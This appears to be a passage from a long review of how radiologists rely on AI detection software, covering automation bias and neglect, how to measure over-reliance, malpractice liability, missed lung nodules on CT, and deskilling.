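The four cancers were easy to spot, since the radiologists almost never missed them without AI. The simulated tool labelled 4 of 45 cancers and 37 of 45 healthy X-rays "Normal", so the label has a likelihood ratio of about 0.11. By Bayes' theorem, it should lower a radiologist's confidence that there is a tumour from 95% to about 67%, or from 80% to about 30%. Even a 30% chance of lung cancer is reason enough for a CT. The radiologists didn't know these error rates, only that the tool had an ROC area above 0.85, but it is hard to justify missing a quarter or a third of such cancers on that basis.

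The smaller differences between the AI sessions are less certain. With five radiologists and four cancers, each session had 20 readings in which a cancer could be missed, so the drop in misses from 33.0% to 20.7% with the box comes to two or three readings. Every radiologist also did the session with the box last, after seeing the X-rays three times. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on marked X-rays and left more attention for the unmarked ones, but practice could also explain the drop.

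In an older mammography experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, one group of readers used a detection tool and a separate group did not. When the tool failed to mark a cancer, 21% of the readers who had it reported the cancer, compared with 46% of those who didn't.

Prinster and Mahmood (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, tested whether the form of an explanation changes how readily doctors accept advice. They recruited 220 doctors, 132 of them radiologists, to read eight chest X-rays each. A simulated assistant gave a diagnosis with either a box around the suspicious area (a local explanation) or similar images from earlier patients (a global explanation). The advice was right in three-quarters of cases.

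Doctors diagnosed correctly 92.8% of the time when correct AI advice came with a box on the image and 85.3% when it came with similar cases, according to RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024). When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference too small to be meaningful. The boxes also made doctors accept advice faster, whether or not it was right.

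The doctors looked at each X-ray before the advice appeared, as in second-reader use, and were still wrong about three-quarters of the time when the advice was wrong. However, they didn't have to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the advice. Doctors may find it easy to abandon a first impression they haven't recorded, and the experiment can't show how many had the right diagnosis in mind beforehand.

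All of these experiments used flat images and simulated AI. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, used a commercial program and scans made of slices, which brings their study closer to chest CT. Nine readers searched 20 MR scans of the brain's arteries for bulges called aneurysms. They read each scan twice, once with the program's marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. On half of the scans, the program had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a vessel, as an aneurysm.

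In 19 of 30 readings without the marks, three trainees with at most a year's experience of brain imaging were certain that these harmless spots were not aneurysms. With the marks, they were certain in only 7 of 30, and they recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times instead of 9. Three board-certified radiologists were certain in 18 of 30 readings without the marks and 14 with them, while three neuroradiologists were certain in 19 both times. Experience protected readers much more than it did in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, perhaps because someone who knows what a normal arterial loop looks like can easily check a mark on an artery, whereas a BI-RADS category doesn't point to anything specific.

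The same marks helped the trainees find every aneurysm, up from 69% without the marks. Kim and colleagues chose the scans because they contained false marks, so the study tests commission errors and provides little evidence about omission errors.

People may follow wrong advice from another person much as they follow it from an AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers gave doctors the same incorrect advice and attributed it to either an AI or a human expert. The doctors' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

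### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

The largest experiment in this section suggests the opposite. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists used a slider to give the probability of each finding and stated whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. In some readings they also saw probabilities from CheXpert, an algorithm Stanford researchers trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. The main analysis covers two broad categories, lung opacities and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

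The researchers didn't plant any errors. They told the radiologists how the algorithm had performed in earlier tests and showed them 50 examples of its output. Many findings on a chest X-ray have no definitive test, so the researchers used the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer.

The algorithm's ROC area was 0.85, higher than 78% of the radiologists'. An ideal combination of algorithm and radiologist would have reached 0.88. When the radiologists could see the algorithm's output, their estimates moved about 18% closer to it but, on average, no closer to the correct answer. They also took about 4% longer.

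To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each opinion:

odds with AI = (radiologist's own odds)^d × (likelihood ratio of the AI result)^b

If b and d are both 1, the formula is Bayes' theorem, with the prior odds already included in the radiologist's own odds. A lower exponent means the radiologist gives that evidence less weight. Agarwal and colleagues call it automation bias when b is larger than d and automation neglect when b is smaller. In the best-fitting version of the model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave their own reading nearly as much weight as they should have and gave the algorithm far too little.

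They also wrongly treated the algorithm's output as independent of their own reading, although both opinions came from the same X-ray. The model fitted best when it included this error. Say a finding is present in 10% of patients. A radiologist notices a faint haze and puts the chance at 40%, and the algorithm puts it at 30%. Because 30% is still above 10%, a radiologist who takes the two estimates as independent would count the algorithm's answer as further support. The correct rule for independent evidence would give 72%, and the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated give 50%. But if the algorithm was responding to the same haze, its answer adds little or nothing, and the radiologist has no reason to go above 40%.

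In the experiment, radiologists raised their estimates on average when the algorithm's probability was between 20% and 60%, although correct use of the algorithm would have lowered them. Their accuracy improved when the algorithm gave a finding a very low probability and got worse when the probability was intermediate, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

In Ruth's case, these weights would lower a radiologist's estimate from 69% to about 55%. The estimate should fall to 25% if the tool's errors are independent of the radiologist's, but 55% is about right if the tool misses half of the clots like hers. In that case, giving the tool too little weight happens to offset ignoring the overlap between their errors. The weights come from chest X-rays and an algorithm that reports probabilities, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a radiologist's final estimate isn't enough to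 judge whether the reasoning was sound.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that it would usually be better to give a case either to the algorithm alone or to a radiologist alone. For lung opacities, they calculate that when a missed finding is serious enough, 51% of cases should go to a radiologist, mostly without AI. This approach doesn't carry over well to nodule tools on chest CT, because it deals with one finding at a time and a chest CT report has to cover the whole scan.

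### Whether the two sets of results conflict

Radiologists can give the AI too little weight on average and still do badly when it is wrong. The experiments with planted errors mainly report results from cases where the AI is wrong, and any reader who gives its advice some weight is likely to do worse in those cases. Even a perfect Bayesian would lower their estimate for Ruth's scan from 69% to 25% and might miss a real clot. Because the same reliance on the AI improves a reader's results when it is right, poor results under wrong advice show bias only if they are worse than they had to be to gain that improvement.

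Even so, the averaging can't explain everything. A radiologist who is 80% sure of an abnormality, and then sees an AI result that should cut the odds tenfold, should end up 29% sure. With the weights from the chest X-ray experiment, the radiologist would still be 65% sure and would probably keep the original diagnosis. Radiologists like that would have followed wrong suggestions far less often than those in the mammography experiment seem to have.

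A more likely explanation is that the experiments gave people different reasons to trust the software. Dratsch and colleagues began by showing radiologists ten correct suggestions. By a standard rule of thumb, someone who knew nothing about the tool beforehand should then estimate an 11 in 12 (92%) chance that its next suggestion would be right, but only 70% were right in the main part of the experiment. Kim and colleagues also began by showing their readers five correctly marked aneurysms, partly to build trust. Agarwal and colleagues instead described the algorithm's real performance, and its later output matched that description. So some of the apparent over-reliance in the other studies was reasonable trust based on a misleading track record.

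The share of wrong advice also matters. It was 30% in the mammography test set, 25% in the study by Prinster and Mahmood, and 13% in the study by Bernstein and colleagues. Sánchez points out that the mammography figure is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. Radiologists who use a product for months would probably notice if it were wrong in 30% of cases and trust it less. If it were wrong in 1% of cases, they might trust it more than the readers in these studies did and be less prepared for an error.

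Radiologists may also be unusually likely to believe planted errors. A researcher who labels an obvious cancer "Normal" creates an error that a good algorithm would seldom make. A real algorithm's wrong answers often have low confidence, and a display of probabilities lets the radiologist see that. But many commercial detection tools show only a mark or no mark, which hides low confidence as completely as the labels in Bernstein's experiment did.

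The averages also combine results from very different radiologists. In the chest X-ray experiment, 48% of the radiologists did better with the algorithm, and the radiologists varied in how they weighed its answer against their own. A department could easily have some radiologists who ignore the software and others who follow it too readily.

The two lines of research agree that radiologists are poor at telling when to trust the software. Trusting it uniformly more or less wouldn't solve that. Neither line has tested this on chest CT, where radiologists usually see a box that they can check by scrolling through the slices. When there is no box, they have less information to check, and this is the situation most like seeing an X-ray with a cancer labeled "Normal".

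### How to measure over-reliance

Readers' accuracy when the AI is wrong is the easiest measure to collect, because each reader needs to see each case only once. But it also reflects errors they would have made without the AI. To exclude those errors, researchers can record each reader's own answer before showing the AI's, then count how often wrong advice changes a correct answer to an incorrect one.

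*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used this measure in pathology. In the study, 28 experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first unaided and then, after a two-week break, with an AI estimate on screen. Wrong AI estimates led them to abandon correct first answers at a rate of 7%, compared with 6% to 11% in an earlier review of other medical fields. A time limit on half of the images didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

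A figure of 7% and an accuracy of 20% under wrong advice could describe similar behaviour, even though the first sounds much less alarming. For example, a reader might assess 100 scans, first alone and then with AI advice that is wrong on ten of them. Alone, the reader gets eight of those ten right. With the advice, the reader changes five of the eight correct answers, which leaves three right and an accuracy under wrong advice of 30%. The overturned answers make up 5% of all scans but 63% of the correct answers that the advice contradicted, so a rate like this is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of.

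A study that counts reversals needs a control group that reads twice without AI, to show how many reversals would have happened anyway. It should also count the wrong answers that good advice corrected. Counting reversals may also understate over-reliance in concurrent use, because a radiologist who has just committed to an answer may defend it more stubbornly than one who sees the AI output from the start.

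If the answer is a number, researchers can calculate the weight of advice: the change in the reader's estimate divided by the gap between the advice and the reader's first estimate. A pathologist who first estimates 40% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of advice of 0.5. That would be about right if the advice were independent and came from someone equally skilled. Rosbach and colleagues report that people typically move only about 30% of the way towards outside advice, but that GPs using an AI tool to assess cancer risk moved 54% of the way. In their own experiment, the AI estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's first estimate did, and time pressure increased the AI's influence.

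The weight of advice doesn't measure whether the advice was good. A reader who moves only a third of the way towards a bad estimate has still made a mistake, while moving all the way is sensible if the estimate is excellent. Hospital figures on how often radiologists agree with their software have the same weakness. A convincing study would need the reader's own answer, the AI output, the final answer and the truth for each case, and enough AI errors to analyse. The Nottingham mammography study came fairly close, because its readers assessed every case with and without AI.

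### Fear of liability

A radiologist can estimate the probability of a finding correctly and still make the wrong decision about reporting it, because that decision also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If a false alarm is half as bad as a miss, the radiologist should report a finding when its probability is above 33% (odds of 1 to 2). Agarwal and colleagues inferred this ratio from their radiologists' follow-up decisions, as a median across the two categories. With a 33% threshold, the radiologist would report Ruth's suspicious vessel at a probability of 53% and leave it out at 25%.

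The possibility of a lawsuit makes a miss worse for the radiologist. If a miss becomes twice as bad, the threshold for reporting a finding falls from 33% to 20%. The radiologist now reports a finding with a 25% chance of being real, even though their belief about it hasn't changed. If a miss is twice as bad only when the AI has flagged the finding, the radiologist will report flagged findings at 25% and leave out unflagged ones that are just as likely to be real. An observer might call this automation bias because the radiologist appears to be following the software.

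Experiments with mock juries suggest that overriding an AI's flag carries a higher legal risk. In a study published in *NEJM AI*, participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed on a CT scan. Just over 56% sided with the patient who was suing when the story didn't mention AI, and half did when the AI had also found no bleed, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The share rose to 72.9% when the AI had flagged the bleed, as Bettelheim (2026) reported for Axios in November in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*. In a case about a lung cancer missed on CT, 78.7% sided with the plaintiff when the AI had detected the cancer.

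Fewer participants ruled against the radiologist when they also learned how often the AI was wrong. This makes sense because overriding a tool that raises many false alarms looks less careless than overriding one that seems infallible.

The participants were members of the public who read a short account and didn't deliberate over real evidence. Every radiologist they judged had missed something serious, and they never considered a case where deferring to a false flag led to an unnecessary scan. A patient who had such a scan would also be less likely to sue. A radiologist who takes the mock trials as a guide would therefore see a clear danger in rejecting flags and very little in accepting them.

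How the radiologist uses the software also seems to affect malpractice risk. Members of the same group published a second experiment in *Nature Health* in March 2026. According to the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants considered a case in which the radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. Penn State reported that participants were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, than if the radiologist had read it both before and after. Using the AI as a second reader may therefore offer some legal protection, whatever its effect on accuracy.

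Evidence from treatment decisions also suggests that agreeing with AI is legally safer. Legal researchers surveyed 2,000 US adults about doctors who accepted or rejected AI treatment advice. They concluded that following advice to use a non-standard treatment carried less legal risk than many doctors fear, according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*. But Sánchez notes that a doctor could also be liable for following a wrong recommendation, and there are few court rulings to go by.

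Some evidence suggests that radiologists respond to this pressure. Two of the nine readers in the aneurysm study said they would feel obliged to follow up on a flagged finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it was real. In the study by Bernstein and colleagues, the false alarm rate on wrongly flagged X-rays was 86.0% when the radiologists thought the AI result would stay in the patient's file and 80.5% when they thought it would not. The labels were the same in both sessions and should have affected belief equally, so fear of having a disagreement on record is a plausible reason for the difference. However, the difference amounts to about two of 40 readings, and the radiologists knew nobody could sue them over a research study.

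Agarwal and colleagues tested a related idea, that radiologists revise their estimates upwards in response to AI but never downwards, because liability makes them reluctant to rule anything out. Their data didn't fit this idea. When the algorithm was confident that a finding was absent, the radiologists lowered their estimates and became more accurate. But this result is about what radiologists believed in an experiment without legal consequences. In a hospital, they might also lower their estimates but still recommend a scan to be safe.

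Dratsch, quoted in RSNA's news report on the mammography experiment, suggests that people are less prone to automation bias if they feel accountable for their own decisions. That could be true when a radiologist expects to explain the reasoning behind a report. It is less likely when the radiologist mainly worries about a record showing that they overruled the software when it was right.

According to a September 2026 article cited by Sánchez, NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims that list the use of AI as a possible factor. In November, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect doctors from liability when AI products harm patients. Sánchez still considers it an untested hypothesis that AI leads to more defensive testing. To test it in a hospital, researchers would have to record both how likely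 the radiologist thinks a finding is and whether the radiologist reports it, because they couldn't tell from the report alone whether the radiologist's belief or threshold for reporting had changed.

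## Lung nodules missed when reading with AI

Radiologists find more lung nodules on chest CT with AI than without it. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies in which the same readers read the same scans with and without AI. With AI, they found about 14 more of every 100 nodules. The full review covers seven studies published between 2010 and 2022, so the oldest tested much cruder software than today's. Singh and colleagues note that their margin of error (11 to 18 points) is too narrow, because the original papers did not report the data needed to account for the same readers and scans appearing twice.

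More detections usually come with more false alarms. *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection* (Geppert, Asgharzadeh and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 11 studies of lung cancer screening with 19,770 participants. AI generally raised sensitivity for cancerous nodules by 3 to 15 percentage points and lowered specificity by 6 to 8 points. In a million people screened, of whom 5,000 have lung cancer, these changes would mean finding 150 to 750 more cancers and sending 59,700 to 79,600 more people without cancer for follow-up scans.

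Geppert and colleagues judged all 11 studies to be at high risk of bias. One study compared two radiographers (the staff who operate scanners) using AI with radiologists working without it, so the difference could be due to the readers as well as the AI. Specificity also doesn't always fall much with AI. In a reader study described in AuntMinnie's *AI improves radiologists' performance for identifying lung cancer on CT*, sensitivity rose from 59% to 73%, while specificity went from 92% to 91%.

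An earlier review, *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment* (Ewals, van der Wulp and colleagues, 2023), found higher sensitivity with AI in all 12 detection studies that reported it. The largest rise, from 34% to 88%, came from a study that counted every nodule found by the AI, the radiologists or both as real. Under that rule, none of the AI's marks can be false positives, so a reader who accepts them all is bound to do well. Many of the studies also excluded patients with lung disease, so they provide little evidence about someone like Ruth.

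### How a higher average can hide missed nodules

As in the earlier mammography example, a large gain in detecting the nodules that the software marks can hide a loss in detecting the ones it doesn't.

Suppose a set of scans contains 100 nodules. The AI marks 80 of them, and a radiologist working alone finds 75. If the radiologist is equally good at finding the 80 nodules the AI marks and the 20 it misses, the 75 consist of 60 from the first group and 15 from the second. The table shows what could happen when the radiologist reads with the AI.

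| How the radiologist reads | Marked nodules reported, of 80 | Unmarked nodules found, of 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Accepts every correct mark, searches as well as before | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Accepts every correct mark, finds half of the unmarked nodules | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Rejects 10% of correct marks, searches as well as before | 72 | 15 | 87 |
| Rejects 10% of correct marks, finds half of the unmarked nodules | 72 | 10 | 82 |
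| Rejects 10% of correct marks, finds 15% of the unmarked nodules | 72 | 3 | 75 |

Each total comes from the same formula:

share of nodules found = m × a + (1 − m) × u

Here m is the share of nodules that the AI marks, a is the share of correct marks that the radiologist accepts, and u is the share of unmarked nodules that the radiologist finds.

In the third row, the radiologist is much less vigilant, and u falls from 75% to 50%. A study would still show sensitivity rising from 75% to 90%, about the same gain as in the meta-analysis. The AI helped the radiologist find 20 nodules but led them to miss 5 they would have found alone. If Ruth's 6 mm nodule is one of those 5, she would have been better off without the software.

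A radiologist who accepts every correct mark can't find fewer nodules overall with this AI, even after giving up the search entirely, because the AI marks 80 nodules and the radiologist alone finds 75. A loss becomes possible once the radiologist rejects some correct marks. Rejecting 10% leaves 72 marked nodules, 12 more of them than the radiologist would have found alone. To cancel that gain, the radiologist's detection rate for unmarked nodules would have to fall from 75% to 15%, or from 15 nodules to 3.

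The average also doesn't show which kind of mistake radiologists made. Suppose a study finds that radiologists using this AI detect 89 of the 100 nodules. They may have accepted all 80 correct marks but found only 9 of the 20 unmarked nodules, which would mean they relied on the AI too much. Or they may have found 15 of the unmarked nodules, as many as they would have found without the AI, but rejected 6 correct marks, which would mean they relied on it too little. The two problems would need opposite remedies.

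### How realistic the example is

In *Validation of a deep learning computer aided system*, radiologists reading without software found 72% of the nodules that needed attention in one group of scans and 80% in another. With software, they found 93.5%.

A more doubtful assumption is that the nodules the AI misses are no harder for a radiologist than the rest. *Validation of a commercially available CAD-system for lung nodule detection and characterization* allows a rough check. Of 183 nodules on CT, the program found 149 and a radiologist found 165, and the radiologist missed 12 of the nodules the program found. So the radiologist found 137 of the 149 nodules that the program detected (92%) and 28 of the 34 that it missed (82%). The nodules the program missed were therefore somewhat harder for the radiologist too. With an overlap of that size, the pair in the example would lose only about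 one nodule out of 95.

Whether AI and radiologists miss the same nodules probably depends on the type of nodule. *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists* compared two products with two radiologists at the University of Yamanashi in Japan, on scans from 102 patients with 353 nodules and masses. One product was weak at detecting nodules near the centre of the lungs. The other often missed masses of 3 cm or more, which a radiologist would rarely overlook. Neither radiologist used the AI, so the study doesn't measure reliance on it, but the results suggest that a radiologist and an AI product can each detect lesions the other misses.

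Faint ground-glass nodules are a worrying exception. One of the two radiologists in Yamanashi was much worse at finding ground-glass nodules than solid ones. *Identifying a Critical Blind Spot* reports that commercial software can also fail on very faint ones on low-dose CT. Ground-glass nodules that persist are more likely to be cancerous than solid ones, although they often grow slowly. A radiologist who takes an unmarked lung to be clear is most likely to miss this type of nodule, because both the radiologist and the AI are least reliable at detecting it.

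The example also ignores false marks, which affect how many correct marks a radiologist accepts. In Yamanashi, the two products made 5.3 and 8.0 false marks per scan, compared with 1.6 and 3.6 for the radiologists. Only 37% of one product's marks and 26% of the other's were correct. The scans had thick 5 mm slices, which make it harder to tell a nodule from a vessel, and nearly 40% of the nodules came from six patients. An expert who helped set the correct answers had also seen the readers' and both products' findings. Even so, a radiologist who has to reject two or three marks for each one they accept will probably reject some correct ones.

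A chest X-ray experiment gives an idea of how many correct marks readers dismiss. In *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography*, six readers dismissed 32 of 192 correct marks (17%), mostly on nodules that were hard to see. If the radiologist in the example dismisses 17% of correct marks, they report about 66 of the 80 marked nodules. The gain then disappears when detection of unmarked nodules falls to 43%, instead of 15%.

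In the Nottingham mammography experiment, readers' sensitivity for cancers that the AI had missed fell from 71% to 39%. A proportional fall in the example would reduce detection of unmarked nodules from 75% to 41%. If the radiologist also rejects 17% of the nodules the AI marks, they would find about 75 nodules, no more than without the AI. Researchers observed both effects in two-dimensional images, so the figures may not apply to CT.

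Finally, the example treats all nodules as equally important, although most are harmless. In *The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)*, AI alone missed or underrated the findings in 29 of 990 scans, a false-negative rate of 14%. None of these findings was among the cancers treated during the study, and all 29 scans would have counted as negative under newer criteria. But a pilot of 990 women finds few cancers, so this result could be partly due to chance.

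Older detection software missed some cancers. A 2016 study tested four tools on 50 lung cancers that radiologists had overlooked at one screening and found at a later one. On the earlier scans, the tools detected 56% to 70% of the cancers, according to AuntMinnie's *CAD finds most lung cancers undetected on CT*. The tools could have led to earlier diagnoses for about 30 people. On the later scans, they missed between nine and 13 of the 50, according to Health Imaging's *Cancer-detection software proves a worthy, albeit imperfect, ‘second reader’ of lung CT*. Finding those cancers depended on a radiologist, and the study could not show whether radiologists would still have noticed them after seeing the software's results.

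### The number missing from CT studies

It is very hard to find a figure for how often readers detect nodules on CT that the AI missed, with and without its output on screen. None of the seven studies that Singh and colleagues reviewed published results for each reader and case, which would have allowed others to calculate it. The other CT reader studies described here don't report this figure either.

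It shouldn't be difficult to calculate sensitivity separately for nodules the AI marked and nodules it didn't. In a typical reader study, the researchers already have the positions of every nodule and AI mark, and each reader's answers from both sessions. The unmarked group may be small, since a good tool misses few nodules, and one study might not have enough of them for a firm answer. But several studies that published the split could be combined.

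Papers on nodule software also tend to be vague about how radiologists used it. Ewals and colleagues reviewed 17 studies and found that only eight explained what radiologists could do with the AI results, three of them only briefly. Without that information, readers may not know whether the radiologists had to search the rest of the lung after checking the software's marks.

*The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers* (Nair, Screaton and colleagues, 2017) gives a clearer account, using marks made by trained radiographers instead of software. Four radiologists read 369 scans for the UK Lung Cancer Screening trial. For two months, each radiologist read either alone or with nodules a radiographer had already marked, and then switched to the other method. When there were marks, the radiologist accepted, corrected or deleted each one and then searched for nodules the radiographer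 had missed.

Average sensitivity rose from 77.5% to 90.8%, and average reading time fell from 9.1 to 7.2 minutes. The individual results varied widely:

| Radiologist | Nodules found alone | Nodules found with a radiographer's marks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 78.9% | 90.4% |
| B | 79.8% | 98.2% |
| C | 62.2% | 84.5% |
| D | 89.2% | 90.1% |

Radiologist B found almost all the nodules when reading with the radiographers' marks, so B can't have lost much vigilance. Radiologist D's result is harder to interpret. To take part, the radiographers had to find at least 80% of the nodules in a test set. If they also marked 80% of the nodules on D's scans, D should have found about 98% by accepting every correct mark and searching for the rest as well as before. D found 90%, which could have happened if D found only half of the unmarked nodules or rejected a tenth of the correct marks. The unmarked nodules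 may also have been unusually hard to see.

Nair and colleagues don't report how many of the unmarked nodules each radiologist found, so we can't tell which of these explanations is right. Each radiologist also read different scans with each method. Radiologists may trust marks from a colleague and marks from a program differently, although the experiment Sánchez describes found that identical wrong advice had similar effects whether it came from an AI or an expert.

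Randomised trials don't necessarily measure how many nodules radiologists miss when reading with AI. In one recent trial, researchers led by Eui Jin Hwang in Seoul randomly assigned people having a low-dose chest CT to a reading with or without AI. Radiology Business' *New real-world evidence supports the use of AI in lung cancer screening* describes reading time as the main outcome and nodule detection rates as a secondary one. A detection rate counts the nodules radiologists reported. It can rise because they found more real nodules or because they accepted more false marks, and it doesn't include nodules that both they and the AI missed.

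### Radiologists who overruled the software

Radiologists at Massachusetts General Hospital did not copy the software's output. Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues compared an FDA-cleared tool's output with the reports for 650 consecutive chest CT scans. The 18 chest radiologists who wrote the reports could see the output as they worked. The report and the AI agreed completely about nodules in 104 scans and differed in the other 546 (84%). A radiologist with 21 years of experience reviewed these disagreements and sided with the report in all but two.

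Some of the disagreements were minor, such as a different size for a harmless nodule. But Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues classified the disagreements in 340 of the 546 scans as involving "actionable" nodules, which could change the patient's care. In 180 of these 340 scans, the tool had missed an actionable nodule or marked one that the radiologist didn't accept. In the rest, it had the size, type or location wrong.

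These results are strong evidence against the idea that radiologists always defer to a nodule detector. They fit the Yamanashi figures, since people who see several false marks on every scan soon learn to distrust the marks. They also fit the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which radiologists gave the algorithm too little weight.

The near-perfect score for the reports is less convincing because the reviewing radiologist saw both the AI output and the original report, and knew which answer came from a colleague. A fairer test would have hidden the source of each answer, or used an expert who read the scans from scratch. It is also unclear how many radiologists deliberately rejected the AI's findings. Some may never have looked at them, and others may have left tiny nodules out of their reports because they thought them not worth mentioning.

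The count of 340 important disagreements may also be too high. The paper defines actionable nodules as generally those in category 3 or above of Lung-RADS, a standard scale for screening scans, and gives solid nodules of at least 6 mm as an example. But its illustrations include a 4 mm nodule and a 2 mm nodule that the AI missed, both labelled actionable. Lung-RADS puts a new solid nodule of 4 mm in category 3, which might explain the first label, but it has no such rule for a 2 mm nodule. If the researchers classified many other tiny nodules as actionable, the total overstates how serious the tool's misses were.

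The study's biggest limitation for assessing automation bias is that it looked for errors only where the report and the AI disagreed. If the AI missed an 8 mm nodule and the radiologist, reassured by the absence of a mark, missed it too, the report and the AI would agree, and the scan could be among the 104 that nobody reviewed. A false mark that the radiologist accepted would also count as agreement. The study could therefore detect radiologists overruling the AI, but it had almost no chance of detecting the omission and commission errors that over-reliance causes. Detecting those would require rereading all 650 scans without seeing the reports or the AI output.

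### Misses over years of use

Most reader studies last a few weeks, but radiologists might come to rely on a tool more as they get used to it. In *Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy of Lung Nodules in Chest Computed Tomography*, Liu, Wu and colleagues looked at reports on 12,889 patients at two Beijing hospitals between 2018 and 2022. They counted a miss when a senior radiologist, correcting a junior's draft report, added a nodule the junior had left out.

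At Anzhen Hospital, the juniors' miss rate fell from 8.4% before AI was introduced to 5.2% afterwards, while their false-positive rate rose from 2.4% to 9.8%. At Tsinghua Changgung Hospital, the miss rate hardly changed (11.0% before and 11.3% after). Anzhen's miss rate was 7.1% in the first year of AI use, 4.4% in the second and 4.1% in the third, so these figures show no sign that the juniors were becoming careless.

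But the senior radiologists could also see the AI output, and a nodule that both radiologists overlooked would not count as a miss. The measured miss rate could therefore fall while the true rate rose. The share of inpatients in Anzhen's sample also fell, from 34% before the AI to 15% afterwards, and nodules may be harder to spot in sicker patients.

Long-term use of the software could also make radiologists worse at reading scans without it. This loss of skill, often called deskilling, differs from automation bias because it appears when there is no AI output to rely on. The two could have the same cause if radiologists who let the software search for nodules get less practice at searching themselves.

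The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. In his review, Sánchez found direct evidence in only one study, in which Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced a detection tool. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The patients in the two periods may have differed, and three months is a short time for judging a trend.

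By contrast, in a long-term colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, doctors with high detection rates kept up their improved performance when they worked without the AI tool, according to *Reply to Henry and East*, a 2026 response to critics of the study. The doctors switched between working with and without AI throughout, so they never relied on it in every procedure for a long period. Colonoscopy also requires steering the camera and exposing the bowel wall, and a decline in that skill would have no equivalent in reading a CT scan.

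Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance*, studied three senior radiologists who had used nodule software for about 26 months. The radiologists stopped using the software and reread 980 chest CT scans that they had reported before they ever used AI. They read them again after three months without AI.

| Reading | Scans with at least one reported nodule, of 980 | Share |
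|---|---|---|
| Original report, before any AI use | 370 | 37.8% |
| Reread just after stopping AI | 260 | 26.5% |
| Reread three months later | 423 | 43.2% |

The drop after the radiologists stopped using the software is what one would expect if they had come to rely on it to find nodules. A hospital might see a similar drop if its AI failed for a day. However, most of the change involved nodules of 5 mm or less, which rarely need treatment or even a follow-up scan.

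There are good reasons to doubt that the radiologists lost any skill. Wu and colleagues had no independent record of which scans contained nodules, so they could measure only how often the radiologists reported one. Some of the 110 scans in which the radiologists no longer reported a nodule at the first reread may never have contained one. The radiologists might also have seen the same tiny spots as before and decided they weren't worth reporting, perhaps because years of false marks had made them stricter. That would change their decision threshold, but not necessarily their ability to tell a nodule from a vessel.

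The final figure is even harder to explain by lost skill. If the radiologists had lost an ability and then regained it, the share should have returned to about 37.8%. Instead, they reported nodules on 53 more scans than they had originally. Something other than recovery must have raised the number, perhaps a lower threshold for reporting nodules, closer attention to them because of the study, or seeing the same scans for a third time. That factor could also have contributed to the earlier changes.

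The original reports are a poor baseline because the radiologists wrote them during ordinary clinical work but did the rereads from the images alone. The two rereads are easier to compare because the radiologists did both in the same way, without AI. The number of scans with a reported nodule rose by 163 from the first reread to the second. A return of old search habits could account for part of that rise. Measuring how much would have required an expert check of the scans and a second group of radiologists who had never used AI but reread their own old scans on the same schedule.

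## Nodule tools and missed findings of other kinds, such as consolidation

A nodule tool can mark nodules that a less careful radiologist overlooks, but it does not mark consolidations. If radiologists found 90 of 100 consolidations without the software and 85 with it, its marks would not offset the five additional misses.

AuntMinnie's *How consistent are rads in reporting incidental findings on LDCT?* describes a lung cancer screening study in which 93.9% of CT scans had an incidental finding, meaning one that wasn't the target of the scan. In 62.5% of patients, at least one of these findings was significant. Radiologists' rates of reporting significant findings ranged from 24% to 78%, so a small effect of software would be hard to distinguish from differences between radiologists.

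### What the software does with a consolidation

A nodule model learns from scans on which experts have marked the nodules. Anything they left unmarked, including pneumonia, counts as background. Sourlos, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection*, note that most published models were developed using the same public collection of scans, LIDC-IDRI, or its subset LUNA16.

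A nodule tool will most likely leave a consolidation unmarked. The software may exclude it at the first step, when it outlines the lungs. Air is dark on CT, and an outlining method that relies on this can mistake a white consolidation next to the chest wall for part of the wall. If the outline includes the consolidation, the software then searches for small, rounded spots, and the middle of a 5 cm white patch contains none.

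The software may also mark part of the consolidation as a nodule. Consolidations often have lumpy edges, and pneumonia can leave small separate patches nearby. Sourlos and colleagues warn that if developers leave COVID patients out of the training scans, a model may wrongly mark lung changes from COVID as nodules.

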